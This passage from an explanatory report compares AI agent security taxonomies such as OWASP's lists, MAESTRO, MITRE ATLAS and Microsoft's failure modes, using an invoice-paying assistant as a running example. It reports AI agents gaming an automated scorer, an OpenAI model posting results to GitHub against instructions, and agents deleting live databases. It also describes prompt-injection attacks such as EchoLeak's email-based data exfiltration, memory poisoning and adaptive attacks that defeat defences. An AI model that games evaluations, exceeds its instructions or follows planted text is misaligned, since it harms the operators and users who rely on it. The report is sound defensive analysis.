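| Agent that uses other companies' tools | High | ASI02, 03, 04, 07, 09 |
| Several agents within one organisation | High | ASI03, 06, 07, 08, 10 |
| Agents spread across organisations | Critical | ASI03, 04, 07, 08, 10 |

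Dana's assistant is closest to the fifth row. It cannot run code, so her developer could skip ASI05 and start with the other six.

The ratings are a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a very high severity score, yet the product it affected has the lowest rating in the table. An agent running in Cursor, whose row is rated low to medium, deleted PocketOS's live database. An operator of a low-rated product may have fewer parts to secure, but still has to consider what the agent can read and delete.

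The last three rows also leave out goal hijacking (ASI01). Agents in those deployments still read emails and web pages, and in Triedman and colleagues' experiments a single web page often made a multi-agent system run malicious code. The entries in those rows are better read as additions to ASI01 than as replacements for it.

### Least agency

The Top 10 begins with two design principles, least agency and observability, according to HUMAN Security, a company that detects automated traffic on websites. Least agency means giving an agent no more autonomy than its job justifies. ThreatLocker, another security company, says that in practice this means limiting what an agent can use, under what conditions, and which actions it can take without oversight.

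The principle resembles least privilege, the older rule that a program should have only the access it needs, but agents with the same access can have different amounts of agency. Suppose one version of Dana's assistant pays an invoice as soon as it finds one, while another prepares the payment and leaves it for her to send. Both need access to her inbox and bank account, but the second has less agency because it doesn't decide when money leaves the account.

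Least agency can also mean not using an agent at all. If Corner Print charged the same amount every month, Dana could set up a standing order with her bank. No model would read an email or choose an account number, so a planted instruction would have no model to influence. David C similarly suggests that a language model may not suit a job whose remaining risk is too high.

The principle of "no more autonomy than the job justifies" is harder to apply when a job needs some judgement. It doesn't specify how much autonomy is justified, and two reasonable people could disagree about Dana's assistant. Developers can reduce autonomy by having a person approve more actions, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command when asked. Removing a choice from the agent will often work better. For example, an assistant that can pay only accounts in Dana's supplier register has less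 autonomy, and Dana has no extra requests to approve.

Observability means the operator can see what the agent is doing and reconstruct it later. This is the main remedy for untraceable actions (T8). It also helps with least agency, because logs show which tools an agent never uses and the developer can remove them.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, published MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) in February 2025. Using it, a developer divides a system into seven layers, lists the threats to each, and then looks for attacks that cross layers.

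| Layer | What it contains | Possible threat to Dana's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | Someone tampered with the model's training data |
| 2. Data operations | Memory, databases and document search | A fraudster's account number is in a saved note |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that runs the loop and calls tools | A flaw lets a malformed tool call avoid a check |
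| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, containers and networks | An attacker takes over the server |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | An attacker deletes the record of a payment |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access controls and policies, which apply to all the other layers | A policy engine has the wrong payment limit |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The users, applications and other agents that the agent deals with | A fake agent poses as Corner Print's |

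EchoLeak shows why it helps to look across layers. The malicious email entered Copilot's context through document search, in the second layer. The stolen data then left through a Teams service on a list of approved sites, and that list belongs to the infrastructure and its security rules. Someone who examined only the search system or the list could have thought it was working as intended.

MAESTRO covers more than OWASP's taxonomy because it includes threats to ordinary software and machine-learning models as well as to agents specifically. Its fifth layer also prompts developers to consider whether someone could interfere with the tests themselves, which OWASP doesn't list as a separate threat. This matters in practice because many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident began by looking for ways to fool the automated scorer.

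OWASP describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE but chose not to follow it or any other method, because it was concerned that a formal method could put off newcomers and it wanted to deal only with agents. Ken Huang, who created MAESTRO, was also a core contributor to OWASP's taxonomy, and OWASP still recommends that teams choose a method that suits them and consider what MAESTRO adds.

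The layers are most useful to a team that built its own agent and can inspect every part of it. A company that buys an assistant usually can't see how the supplier trained the model or how the framework checks tool calls, so it can do little with the first and third layers except ask the supplier about them.

### Attackers' techniques in MITRE ATLAS and Cisco's framework

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its design follows ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS groups attack techniques by tactic, which is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as getting into a system or staying there. The techniques it lists for agents include poisoning an agent's context, changing its configuration and sending data out through its tools.

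Thinking in stages helps investigators after an attack. In the MemoryTrap case, a malicious package altered Claude Code's memory files and a setting, and the agent later gave bad security advice. An investigator who knew only about the advice could work backwards, asking first what kept putting the malicious text into the agent's context and then how it got onto the machine. Classifying the attack as OWASP's T1 identifies the poisoned memory but wouldn't lead the investigator to the changed setting.

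ATLAS is less helpful for incidents without an attacker, such as Dana's double payment and the Replit deletion. OWASP lists ATLAS as further reading for its taxonomy, and in January 2026 Sotiropoulos included a mapping between ATLAS and the Agentic Top 10 among the project's plans.

Cisco's Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework, published in December 2025, also starts with the attacker, sorting attacks by objective, then by technique and sub-technique. It covers harmful content as well as security breaches, whereas OWASP's agent lists concentrate on security. A company could therefore use the same scheme to record an assistant that leaked a customer's address and one that an attacker tricked into giving dangerous medical advice.

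### Microsoft's failure modes

Microsoft's taxonomy comes from its AI red team, the staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The original 2025 version covered safety as well as security, including harms that need no attacker, such as an organisation losing knowledge because it has handed too much work to agents. Microsoft (2026) updated the taxonomy in June after another year of red teaming.

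One new entry covers abuse of MCP and plugins, which the original had treated as a compromised function because it was written before these protocols were in common use. It includes poisoned tool descriptions and malicious servers that override the behaviour of trusted ones, as in the WhatsApp attack. OWASP had added an entry for protocol abuse, T16, six months earlier.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had worked independently. Sotiropoulos and colleagues point out that Microsoft's failure modes refer to OWASP's taxonomy, and two members of Microsoft's red team sat on the review board for the Agentic Top 10.

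Another new entry, which Microsoft calls capability or architecture disclosure, covers agents that reveal the names and formats of their tools, the structure of their standing instructions, how their memory works or what makes them ask a person for approval. An attacker may ask for this information or extract it with planted text. Microsoft argues that such a leak from a chatbot mostly harms the company's reputation, while a leak from an agent gives an attacker the details needed to plan an attack instead of guessing. OWASP's agent lists have no direct counterpart, although its list for LLM applications includes system prompt leaks.

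For example, a fraudster who learned that Dana's assistant asks for approval only above £1,000 could send several invoices for £900. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on MELON also support Microsoft's argument, since they succeeded 95 percent of the time when the attacker knew how the defence worked and 76 percent when they didn't. Even the lower rate is high enough that secrecy would not have protected the agent for long. A rule that limits payments to accounts in the supplier register doesn't depend on secrecy, because a fraudster who knows the rule still can't add an account to the register.

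## How the agent lists relate to the lists for LLM applications

OWASP developed its agent lists from its older LLM Top 10, which ranks risks for any application built on a language model. Both kinds of list therefore apply to Dana's assistant, and many of their entries overlap. A developer who has already secured a chatbot needs to know how much of that work carries over to an agent.

### Excessive Agency in three editions

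OWASP published the LLM Top 10 in 2023 and revised it for 2025 and 2026. An entry's code gives its rank and edition, so LLM06:2025 was sixth in the 2025 list.

| Entry (2026 name) | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
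| Unbounded Consumption (2023: Model Denial of Service) | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation (2023: Overreliance) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure (2025: System Prompt Leakage) | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper Output Handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The 2023 edition also had entries for insecure plugins and model theft, which OWASP dropped as separate entries in 2025.

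Excessive Agency means that a model can do more than its job requires. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide from a security-testing company, illustrates the three causes with a tool that summarises emails. The tool only needs to read messages, so it has excessive functionality if it can also send them. It has excessive permissions if it can send them as any user, and excessive autonomy if nobody has to confirm a message before the tool sends it.

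The 2025 entry already covered agents. In Sotiropoulos's summary, the entry describes systems that choose their own extensions and use each output to guide the next action. The Threats and Mitigations taxonomy then split much of it into separate threats, including tool misuse (T2) and privilege compromise (T3).

Excessive Agency rose to third in 2026 as more companies gave models tools. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told the software security company ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began.

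### How OWASP ranked the 2026 edition

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of these records, or 86 percent, were detailed enough for classifiers to sort.

The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of people. They say the incidents still have enough weight to move an entry by a tier when they differ widely from the vote.

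The vote and the incident counts differed most sharply on prompt injection and misinformation. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by an application security company, reports that practitioners voted prompt injection first, but that it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident count.

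A simple average of ranks would not have kept prompt injection in first place. With a rank of 1 in the vote and at best 11 by incident count, it would have averaged at least 3.5:

```
0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5
```

If OWASP had averaged ranks, an entry that came second on both measures would have averaged 2 and beaten it. OWASP therefore probably combined scores instead, so that a large lead in the vote could outweigh a low incident count.

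The two measures agreed much better on Excessive Agency. In OWASP's announcement of the new edition (2026), Michael Bargury of the agent security company Zenity calls it the risk on which the measures agreed most clearly, but Citadelo reports that OWASP has the most confidence in the ranking of Sensitive Information Disclosure. Either way, the case for taking Excessive Agency seriously doesn't depend only on practitioners' opinions.

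Misinformation rose only two places, from ninth to seventh, despite its high incident count. Mend.io, another security company, suggests in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that practitioners think mainly about attackers and overlook failures that don't involve one. It also claims that the incident record shows these failures to be the most expensive, but a count of incidents doesn't measure their cost, and one deleted database may do more damage than a thousand wrong answers.

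The sources of the records probably affected the count too. People can easily recognise and report a chatbot's false answer, and a database of AI harms is a natural place to record it. A hidden instruction in an email is much harder to notice.

Misinformation, formerly called Overreliance, still deserves more attention in agents than one would expect from the old name. Dana's assistant wrongly concluded that the March invoice was unpaid, and money left her account without anyone having to believe the claim. Citadelo describes a remedy in the 2026 edition, called claim-check-act, that separates writing a claim from acting on it. In Dana's case, software would compare the claim with her bank records before allowing the payment.

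### Does defence explain the low count?

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection cases to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP as explaining that teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer clear cases reach public databases and the count understates the risk.

That explanation is possible, but the count alone can't confirm it. The number of recorded incidents depends on how many attacks people attempt, how many succeed and how many successful ones reach a database. These invented figures show how different situations could produce the same count:

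| Situation | Attempts | Succeed | Successful attacks recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 100,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 10 |
| Poor reporting | 10,000 | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Few attackers | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10 |

If defences are strong, 100 attacks succeed, but 10,000 would succeed if operators removed the defences and the success rate rose to 10 percent. If reporting is poor, 1,000 attacks have already succeeded. If there are few attackers, the danger is small for now.

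Researchers could distinguish these situations with better data. If defences explain the low count, logs should contain many blocked attacks, and similar companies with weaker defences should suffer more successful ones. If poor reporting explains it, investigators who examine a random sample of agents' records should find unreported successful attacks. If there are few attackers, an undefended agent put online as bait should attract few serious attempts.

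The evidence so far suggests that few capable attackers are trying. Google's search of public web pages found mostly harmless or crude injections. The defences that Nasr and colleagues tested usually failed against adaptive attacks, so they probably aren't stopping many skilled attackers, though they may stop many unsophisticated ones. Check Point Research's rising detections suggest that attempts are becoming more common, but some of these may be false alarms.

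Poor reporting probably also contributes. If a planted email made Dana's assistant pay a fraudster, she would see an ordinary payment to the wrong account and report invoice fraud to her bank. The case might never reach a database of AI incidents.

Classification could further lower the count for prompt injection. An attack like EchoLeak uses prompt injection to steal data, so someone who gives each incident one label might file it under Sensitive Information Disclosure. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet that entry ranks high on incident counts, so the rankings are hard to explain by defensive effort alone.

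Invicti goes too far in treating the low count as evidence that the defences are working. OWASP could have cited a high count as evidence of danger, so a low count can't also be evidence of danger without data on attempted attacks. The first-place ranking is easier to justify by what a successful injection can do and by how often adaptive attacks succeed in tests.

### A model as a component or an actor

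The 2026 edition distinguishes between a model that is a component of an application and one that is an actor. The LLM Top 10 covers components, and the Agentic Top 10 covers actors. Invicti describes an actor as a model that can invoke tools, keeps memory between sessions and affects other systems.

Suppose a developer uses a model only to label Dana's emails as "invoice" or "other". The model is a component, because fixed software decides what to do with each label. The same model becomes an actor when it can search her inbox, decide which invoice she means and pay it. The distinction depends on what the surrounding software does with the model's output.

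Mend.io suggests asking whether an AI component can call tools or other systems, whether it carries information between sessions, and what it can write to, including the downstream effects. A developer should ask these questions again after every new feature, because adding memory or an MCP server can turn a component into an actor even if the model doesn't change.

The lists overlap because Excessive Agency, an entry in the list for components, is about models that act. OWASP therefore refers readers of that entry, and of Unbounded Consumption, to the Agentic Top 10. According to Invicti, OWASP also says that neither list is complete on its own.

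A system can also combine a model that has no tools with parts that can act. In CaMeL, the quarantined model that extracts an account number from an email has no tools, but the whole system can make a payment. A reviewer who read only the LLM list because that model has no tools would overlook the payment.

### Matching the entries

OWASP calls the threats in its Threats and Mitigations taxonomy "either new or agentic variations of existing threats". It links ten of the 17 threats to entries in the 2025 LLM list. In the table below, an "extension" is a threat that extends one kind of known risk to memory, tools or several agents. A "combination" is a threat that depends on two or more kinds of LLM risk. "New" means only that the LLM list has no close counterpart.

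| Agent threat | Related LLM entries (2025 codes) | Relationship | OWASP's own link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Memory Poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM04), Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM08) | Extension | Yes |
| T2 Tool Misuse | Excessive Agency (LLM06), Supply Chain (LLM03), Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM08) | Combination | Yes |
| T3 Privilege Compromise | Excessive Agency (LLM06) | Extension | Yes |
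| T4 Resource Overload | Unbounded Consumption (LLM10) | Extension | Yes |
| T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks | Misinformation (LLM09) | Extension | Yes |
| T6 Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation | Prompt Injection (LLM01) | Extension | Yes |
| T7 Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors | None | New | No |
| T8 Repudiation & Untraceability | None | New | No |
| T9 Identity Spoofing & Impersonation | None | New | No |
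| T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop | None | New | No |
| T11 Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks | Prompt Injection (LLM01), Improper Output Handling (LLM05) | Combination | Yes |
| T12 Agent Communication Poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM04), Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM08) | Extension | Yes |
| T13 Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | Excessive Agency (LLM06) | Extension | Yes |
| T14 Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems | None | New | No |
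| T15 Human Manipulation | Prompt Injection (LLM01), Misinformation (LLM09) | Combination | No |
| T16 Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse | Prompt Injection (LLM01), Supply Chain (LLM03) | Combination | No |
| T17 Supply Chain Compromise | Supply Chain (LLM03) | Extension | Yes |

OWASP supplies the ten links marked "yes" but not the labels in the third column. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, OWASP describes goal manipulation (T6) as an inherently agentic threat in one passage and as an extension of prompt injection in another. The table labels it an extension because the attacker exploits the same weakness, the model's tendency to follow planted text, to change a longer course of action.

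Anyone who copies these links into a current document has to keep the year in each code. LLM03 meant Supply Chain in 2025 but means Excessive Agency in 2026, so a developer who sees "LLM03" without a year could look up the wrong defences. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the Agentic Top 10 also maps to the LLM list, so the same problem can arise there.

The 2026 edition has also narrowed one gap between the agent lists and Microsoft's taxonomy. Its Hidden Context Exposure entry now covers tool descriptions and other text that the user doesn't see, as well as the system prompt, so it is similar to Microsoft's entry for agents that reveal their capabilities or architecture. SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, reports that developers should assume attackers can discover this text and should keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

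### EchoLeak under both lists

EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how one incident can fit several entries in each list. One reasonable way to classify its steps is:

| Step | LLM Top 10 (2026) | Agentic Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| An email written to match many questions enters Copilot's context | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09) | Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) |
| Copilot follows the instructions in the email | Prompt Injection (LLM01) | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) |
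| Copilot writes private data into its answer | Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) |
| The browser loads an image and sends the data out | Improper Output Handling (LLM10) | No close match |

OWASP's announcement of the Agentic Top 10 classifies the whole attack on Copilot under ASI01. That label describes what went wrong with Copilot's task, but a developer who used only the agent list could overlook the browser's role. In the list for LLM applications, the 2026 entry for Improper Output Handling explicitly covers software that automatically fetches outside material named in a model's answer.

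That entry ranks last in the LLM list, but blocking the automatic image request would have stopped this way of stealing data. Its low rank is a poor reason to address it last in an application that displays links or images.

Sotiropoulos's slides illustrate ASI01 with a variant of EchoLeak in which Copilot sends earlier emails and attachments to the attacker. ASI02 also applies to this variant because the agent misuses an email tool. The attack that Aim Labs demonstrated did not need an email tool.

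### Are the risks new?

Sotiropoulos says that agents bring novel risks, such as attacks across several agents, abuse of agents' identities, insecure protocols, poisoned memory and the difficulty of having people supervise so many actions. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security*, also argues that agents introduce a distinct set of operational risks. London calls an agent's ability to act "a qualitatively different attack surface".

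But ordinary software has always been able to act too, and security engineers already have names for many of these failures. In Sotiropoulos's example of identity abuse, a powerful GitHub token leaks to an agent that should have less authority, and an attacker then gets that agent to expose or delete a private repository. The slides call the agent a confused deputy, a term that dates from 1988.

Mend.io argues that most of the necessary controls are "not new work". It lists least privilege, short-lived credentials, spending limits and human approval for irreversible actions, all of which software security teams have used for two decades. Citadelo says that OWASP's remedies for Excessive Agency have changed little since 2025 because the causes are the same.

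The table of threats gives this view considerable support. Twelve of the 17 threats extend or combine LLM risks. Two of the five marked "new", identity spoofing and untraceable actions, are new only to the LLM list, because STRIDE, an older method for finding software threats, already includes spoofing and repudiation. Overwhelmed reviewers were also a problem long before agents, when monitoring software produced more alarms than security teams could investigate.

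The argument that a threat is new is strongest for misaligned behaviour (T7). A faulty program can delete the wrong file, but it doesn't normally find a way around a restriction to finish its task. One of OpenAI's models did this, without any attack, when it posted results on GitHub despite instructions to post them only to Slack.

Wilson recalls that when the LLM Top 10 first appeared, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful programmers can largely avoid. He now considers prompt injection unavoidable. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo gives the same reason as David C, which is that LLMs have no equivalent to a parameterised query.

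The confused deputy is also an old weakness, but the usual fix doesn't work when a tool call carries no record of where each argument came from. Developers need something like CaMeL's tags to supply that record.

### Choosing controls

A company can often use its existing controls to reduce risks that come from excessive access. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells identity software, recommends giving an agent short-lived, revocable credentials that grant access only to what it needs. These limits work against both attacks and model errors. For Dana, a rule that allows payments only to accounts in her supplier register is more urgent than another filter for suspicious emails.

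Companies that sell security for agents benefit when customers think the risks are entirely new, because new risks seem to require new products. But a developer who treats every agent risk as an old one may put a familiar control in the wrong place. For example, a developer can check training data before training, but an agent may write to its memory every day, so the developer also has to keep checking new memory entries.

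Usage limits have to change too. A limit of one request per minute does little if a single request can start many agents. Suppose each agent starts three others, and this continues for five further levels:

```
1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 agents
```

Stopping after two further levels would leave 13. OWASP's 2026 edition recommends spending caps and circuit breakers, which stop an agent when it repeats or delegates work too many times. Counting only the user's requests would miss this growth.

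Limiting an agent's access reduces the damage from misaligned behaviour but may not reveal it, because an agent can break its instructions using only tools it is allowed to use. The operator also needs tests in which a task conflicts with a restriction, and monitoring that examines the whole sequence of actions. Agents that communicate need to be tested together, because each may behave acceptably alone and still act on a bad request from another.

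Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the emphasis on restrictions. He told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the model generates new behaviour each time. He would give the system better feedback and enough agency to find and fix its own failures.

He is right that an operator can't predict every plan an agent will write, and that more approval steps may not help. But a policy engine can refuse a payment outside Dana's supplier register without predicting the plan. Feedback helps improve an agent after a reversible mistake. The PocketOS agent deleted the live database in nine seconds, so feedback would have come too late.

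## What the taxonomies leave operators to work out

A developer who knows which OWASP entries apply to Dana's assistant still has to turn each recommended defence into working software. That takes operational guidance, meaning instructions specific enough for the developer to configure, test and monitor the defence and respond to incidents. Most entries in a risk taxonomy give only the name of a risk and a general remedy.

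### Applying one remedy

OWASP's recommended remedies for agent communication poisoning (T12) include requiring several agents to agree before the system makes a critical decision. Dana's developer might want to apply this to her coordinator, inbox agent and payments agent.

The developer first has to define which decisions are critical enough to need a vote. Including every payment would make the agents vote even on a £12 software subscription, while including only large payments would let smaller frauds through without a vote. It would be better to require a vote on payments to accounts outside Dana's supplier register, but OWASP couldn't have known about the register.

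The developer also has to decide which agents should vote. The coordinator and the payments agent both rely on the inbox agent's report, so the developer would have to add checkers with their own evidence. Running each checker on a different model costs more and may not help much, because one attack often works on several models.

The number of checkers and the number of votes required affect genuine payments as well as fraudulent ones. If each checker independently approves 20 percent of fraudulent invoices and rejects 5 percent of genuine ones, the results are:

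| Approvals required | Fraudulent invoices paid | Genuine invoices blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 5% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| All five | 0.03% | 22.6% |

Dana might accept the third row for large payments to new suppliers and the second row for everything else. But if all the checkers approve the same 10 percent of fraudulent invoices, no voting rule can stop those invoices from being paid.

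The developer also has to decide what happens when a vote doesn't arrive. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes attacks on approval systems that let a request through after a time limit. For example, an attacker submits a request on a Friday with a two-hour limit, and it takes effect before anyone returns on Monday. The paper recommends refusing by default. This is safer, but an attacker could then block Dana's genuine payments by overloading one checker.

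Finally, the developer needs to test whether the vote works, which means choosing the attacks, the number of attempts and a failure rate that Dana can accept. Even then, the vote might protect her less than a policy engine that compares each account number with her supplier register.

### Threats missing from the lists

OWASP's companion guide for multi-agent systems uses MAESTRO's layers. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) compared the guide with research on how agents interact. They propose 17 more kinds of threat, ten of which they judge to be missing from the guide and seven only partly covered.

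Many of the added threats can arise without an attacker. A goal can drift as each agent restates it for the next. An agent whose job is to check work may inherit permission to carry it out. An agent can persuade a checker through a confident tone alone. One proposed threat comes from a defence, since software that cleans up messages between agents may remove context the recipient needs, causing it to fetch the wrong data or data it should have kept private.

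Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident aimed for a good score instead of doing the task, which gives some support to this work. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's list includes this behavior as "metric overfitting".

The count of ten missing threats is a weak measure of how incomplete OWASP's guidance is, though. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt judged the novelty of their own proposals, some of which overlap, and compared them only with the multi-agent guide. The Agentic Top 10 has an entry for cascading failures (ASI08), which covers at least some of the ways one agent's false claim can spread to others.

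Nguyen and colleagues made a much broader comparison, of 16 security frameworks. They first compiled a technical description of multi-agent systems in 86 chapters, then prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each part and explain why each differed from those facing a single model. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them, and the published list has 193 threats in nine categories. Nguyen and colleagues scored every framework against every threat on a three-point scale and set 2 as the lowest average they would expect.

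OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative came first, with 65.3 percent coverage. It was strongest on the design of a system, while a toolkit from the US Department of Defense did best on development and operation. Yet Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covered a majority of any single category, which is hard to square with 65.3 percent. The two results fit together if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3:

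```
average score:                       0.653 × 3 = 1.96
distance from no coverage to full:   (1.96 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 48%
```

On that reading OWASP fell just short of the expected minimum, and a framework that covered nothing would still have scored 33 percent.

The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, with an average of 1.23, and next lowest on data leakage, at 1.34. Non-determinism means that an agent may act differently when given the same request twice, so an agent that passes an operator's test once may fail it the next time.

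These scores depend heavily on the list of threats, which a model generated and one expert reviewed in the first round. Some entries are near duplicates. At least two deal with interfaces that hide which tools an agent runs when it makes a suggestion. Merging such entries would change the percentages. OWASP's lead is unsurprising, because it wrote its guidance for agents while several of the other frameworks cover AI in general. A framework can also cover a threat without giving an operator much help. OWASP covers T12, but the developer still had to make every decision about the vote.

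### From a named risk to a setting

In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) credit OWASP's Top 10 lists with turning scattered research into clear categories that a team can test. But they find the lists "difficult to operationalize from a mitigating controls perspective" and short on detail about the forms an attack can take.

Chang and colleagues were introducing a rival framework, Cisco's, and in their own comparison it is the only one with full coverage in every row. Its categories are finer, with 40 attack techniques and 112 subtechniques, including separate entries for manipulated tool parameters, poisoned tool descriptions and malicious tools that interfere with trusted ones. However, Chang and colleagues describe catalogues of specific controls as part of their vision for the framework's future, so when they published it, an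 operator looking for settings had much the same problem as with OWASP's lists.

Some practitioners have worked out the controls themselves. Trent's *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2026) gives controls, warning signs and governance checks for each of the ten entries. For goal hijacking (ASI01), he advises developers to separate the standing instructions from all outside data and to treat retrieved text as untrusted until they have validated it. This is closer to something a developer can build, but it leaves open how to separate or validate the text. A developer could follow the advice by using spotlighting or detectors, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat most defences of those kinds.

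OWASP has put its technical detail into separate documents. Its *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0* (2025), published five months before Cisco's criticism, is meant to add concrete recommendations to the threat taxonomy. According to *Practical Takeaways from the OWASP Securing Agentic Apps Guide*, a summary by the security vendor Entro, OWASP recommends logging every tool call with its parameters, monitoring the agent's plans and memory updates, and sending the records to the organisation's security monitoring system. Dana's developer could start on this immediately, though someone would still have to decide which records should raise an alarm.

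The second version, OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026), appeared on 10 November. It covers secure architecture, identity and access, protection while the agent runs, supply chains and assurance testing, for both single agents and groups of agents. OWASP's *Resources Library* also includes the first three parts of a twelve-part playbook on data security, all from the same month. The third part has security patterns and tiered controls for AI memory and other stored data. Cisco's criticism therefore applies more to the lists than to OWASP's guidance as a whole, and it was fairer in 2025 than it is now.

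An operator can't enforce even a precise rule without somewhere to apply it, and a company that buys an assistant may not be able to see its tool calls, let alone block them. The Agent Control Standard is meant to let operators inspect an agent, trace what it did and attach their own monitoring or controls. OWASP announced in September 2026 that it had received the standard as a donation and would use it to extend its guidance towards enforcement while agents run. If Dana's assistant supported the standard, a policy engine could check each payment, but Dana would still have to supply the payment limit and the supplier register.

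OWASP has published a crosswalk, a table that links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in established security, governance and compliance frameworks. A company that already follows one of these frameworks can use the table to find which existing controls relate to memory poisoning, for instance.

A link in the crosswalk does not show that the control works against an agent's version of the problem. The crosswalk might link memory poisoning to a company's rules on who may write to a database. Those rules would not stop the false note about Corner Print, because the assistant had legitimate access when it wrote the note.

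### Tests without a pass mark

OWASP's library also has a red-teaming manual with eight phases, including reconnaissance, exploitation and impact assessment. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt suggest further tests for groups of agents, such as delaying or corrupting messages to see whether the other agents notice, and planting false or harmful content in a few agents to measure how far it spreads under different arrangements of the agents.

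These methods give results such as the share of attacks that succeed, but an operator also needs to know what result is good enough. No single threshold would suit everyone. If 1 percent of attacks succeed and Dana receives five targeted frauds a year, there is about a 5 percent chance that at least one works. With a £1,000 payment limit, her expected loss is £50 a year. At the same rate, a company whose agents read 10,000 malicious messages a year should expect about 100 successful attacks.

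Operators also tend to need more tests than they might think. If 50 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, an operator would need 299 attempts without a single success:

```
0.99^299 = 0.0495
```

This assumes that the test attacks resemble the real ones and that the attempts are independent. A set of old, published attacks doesn't meet the first condition. A developer who relied on such a set would have approved spotlighting, a defense that failed against adaptive attacks.

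An operator needs to set a pass mark for usefulness as well as security, because an agent that refuses every request would pass any test of resistance to attack. The operator also has to repeat the tests after any change that could alter the agent's behaviour, including a new tool, a revised prompt or a model update by the supplier. Chang and colleagues want the industry to adopt standard test suites so that buyers can compare products. That would save each operator from designing its own attacks, but a hospital and a design studio would still need different pass marks.

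### Which risk to tackle first

The Agentic Top 10 puts goal hijacking first for all agents, but a single ranking can't account for what a particular agent is able to do. Suppose Dana's assistant makes six duplicate payments a year, each of which costs her £50 in time and fees to recover, and lets one fraudulent payment through every four years. The duplicates cost her £300 a year. With a payment limit of £1,000, fraud costs her an average of £250 a year, so she should deal with the duplicates first. With a limit of £10,000, fraud costs an average of £2,500 a year, so she should deal with fraud first.

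AIVSS, OWASP's scoring project, is meant to give a more specific answer by scoring individual weaknesses. Version 0.8 updated the scoring method and expanded the advice on assessing agent architectures, according to VPNCentral's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*. Scoring still takes judgement, as the two different severity scores for EchoLeak showed. Dana also needs to know how likely each problem is, because a severe weakness that nobody is likely to exploit may matter less to her than a small mistake that happens often.

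In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand offered a simpler rule in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), whose cybersecurity centre co-wrote it, summarises its main advice as deploying agents incrementally, limiting them to low-risk tasks, strictly controlling their privileges, and keeping them under continuous monitoring and human oversight. Dana could follow this by having the assistant find invoices and prepare payments for a few months before letting it send any. The advice is sensible, but it leaves her to decide when to move to the next stage.

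OWASP's Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, published in June 2026, compares what an organisation deploys with how well it manages it. The model is part of OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) lists six levels of adoption:

| Level | What the organisation has |
|---|---|
| AT0 | AI tools that staff use without approval |
| AT1 | An assistant that a vendor built and controls |
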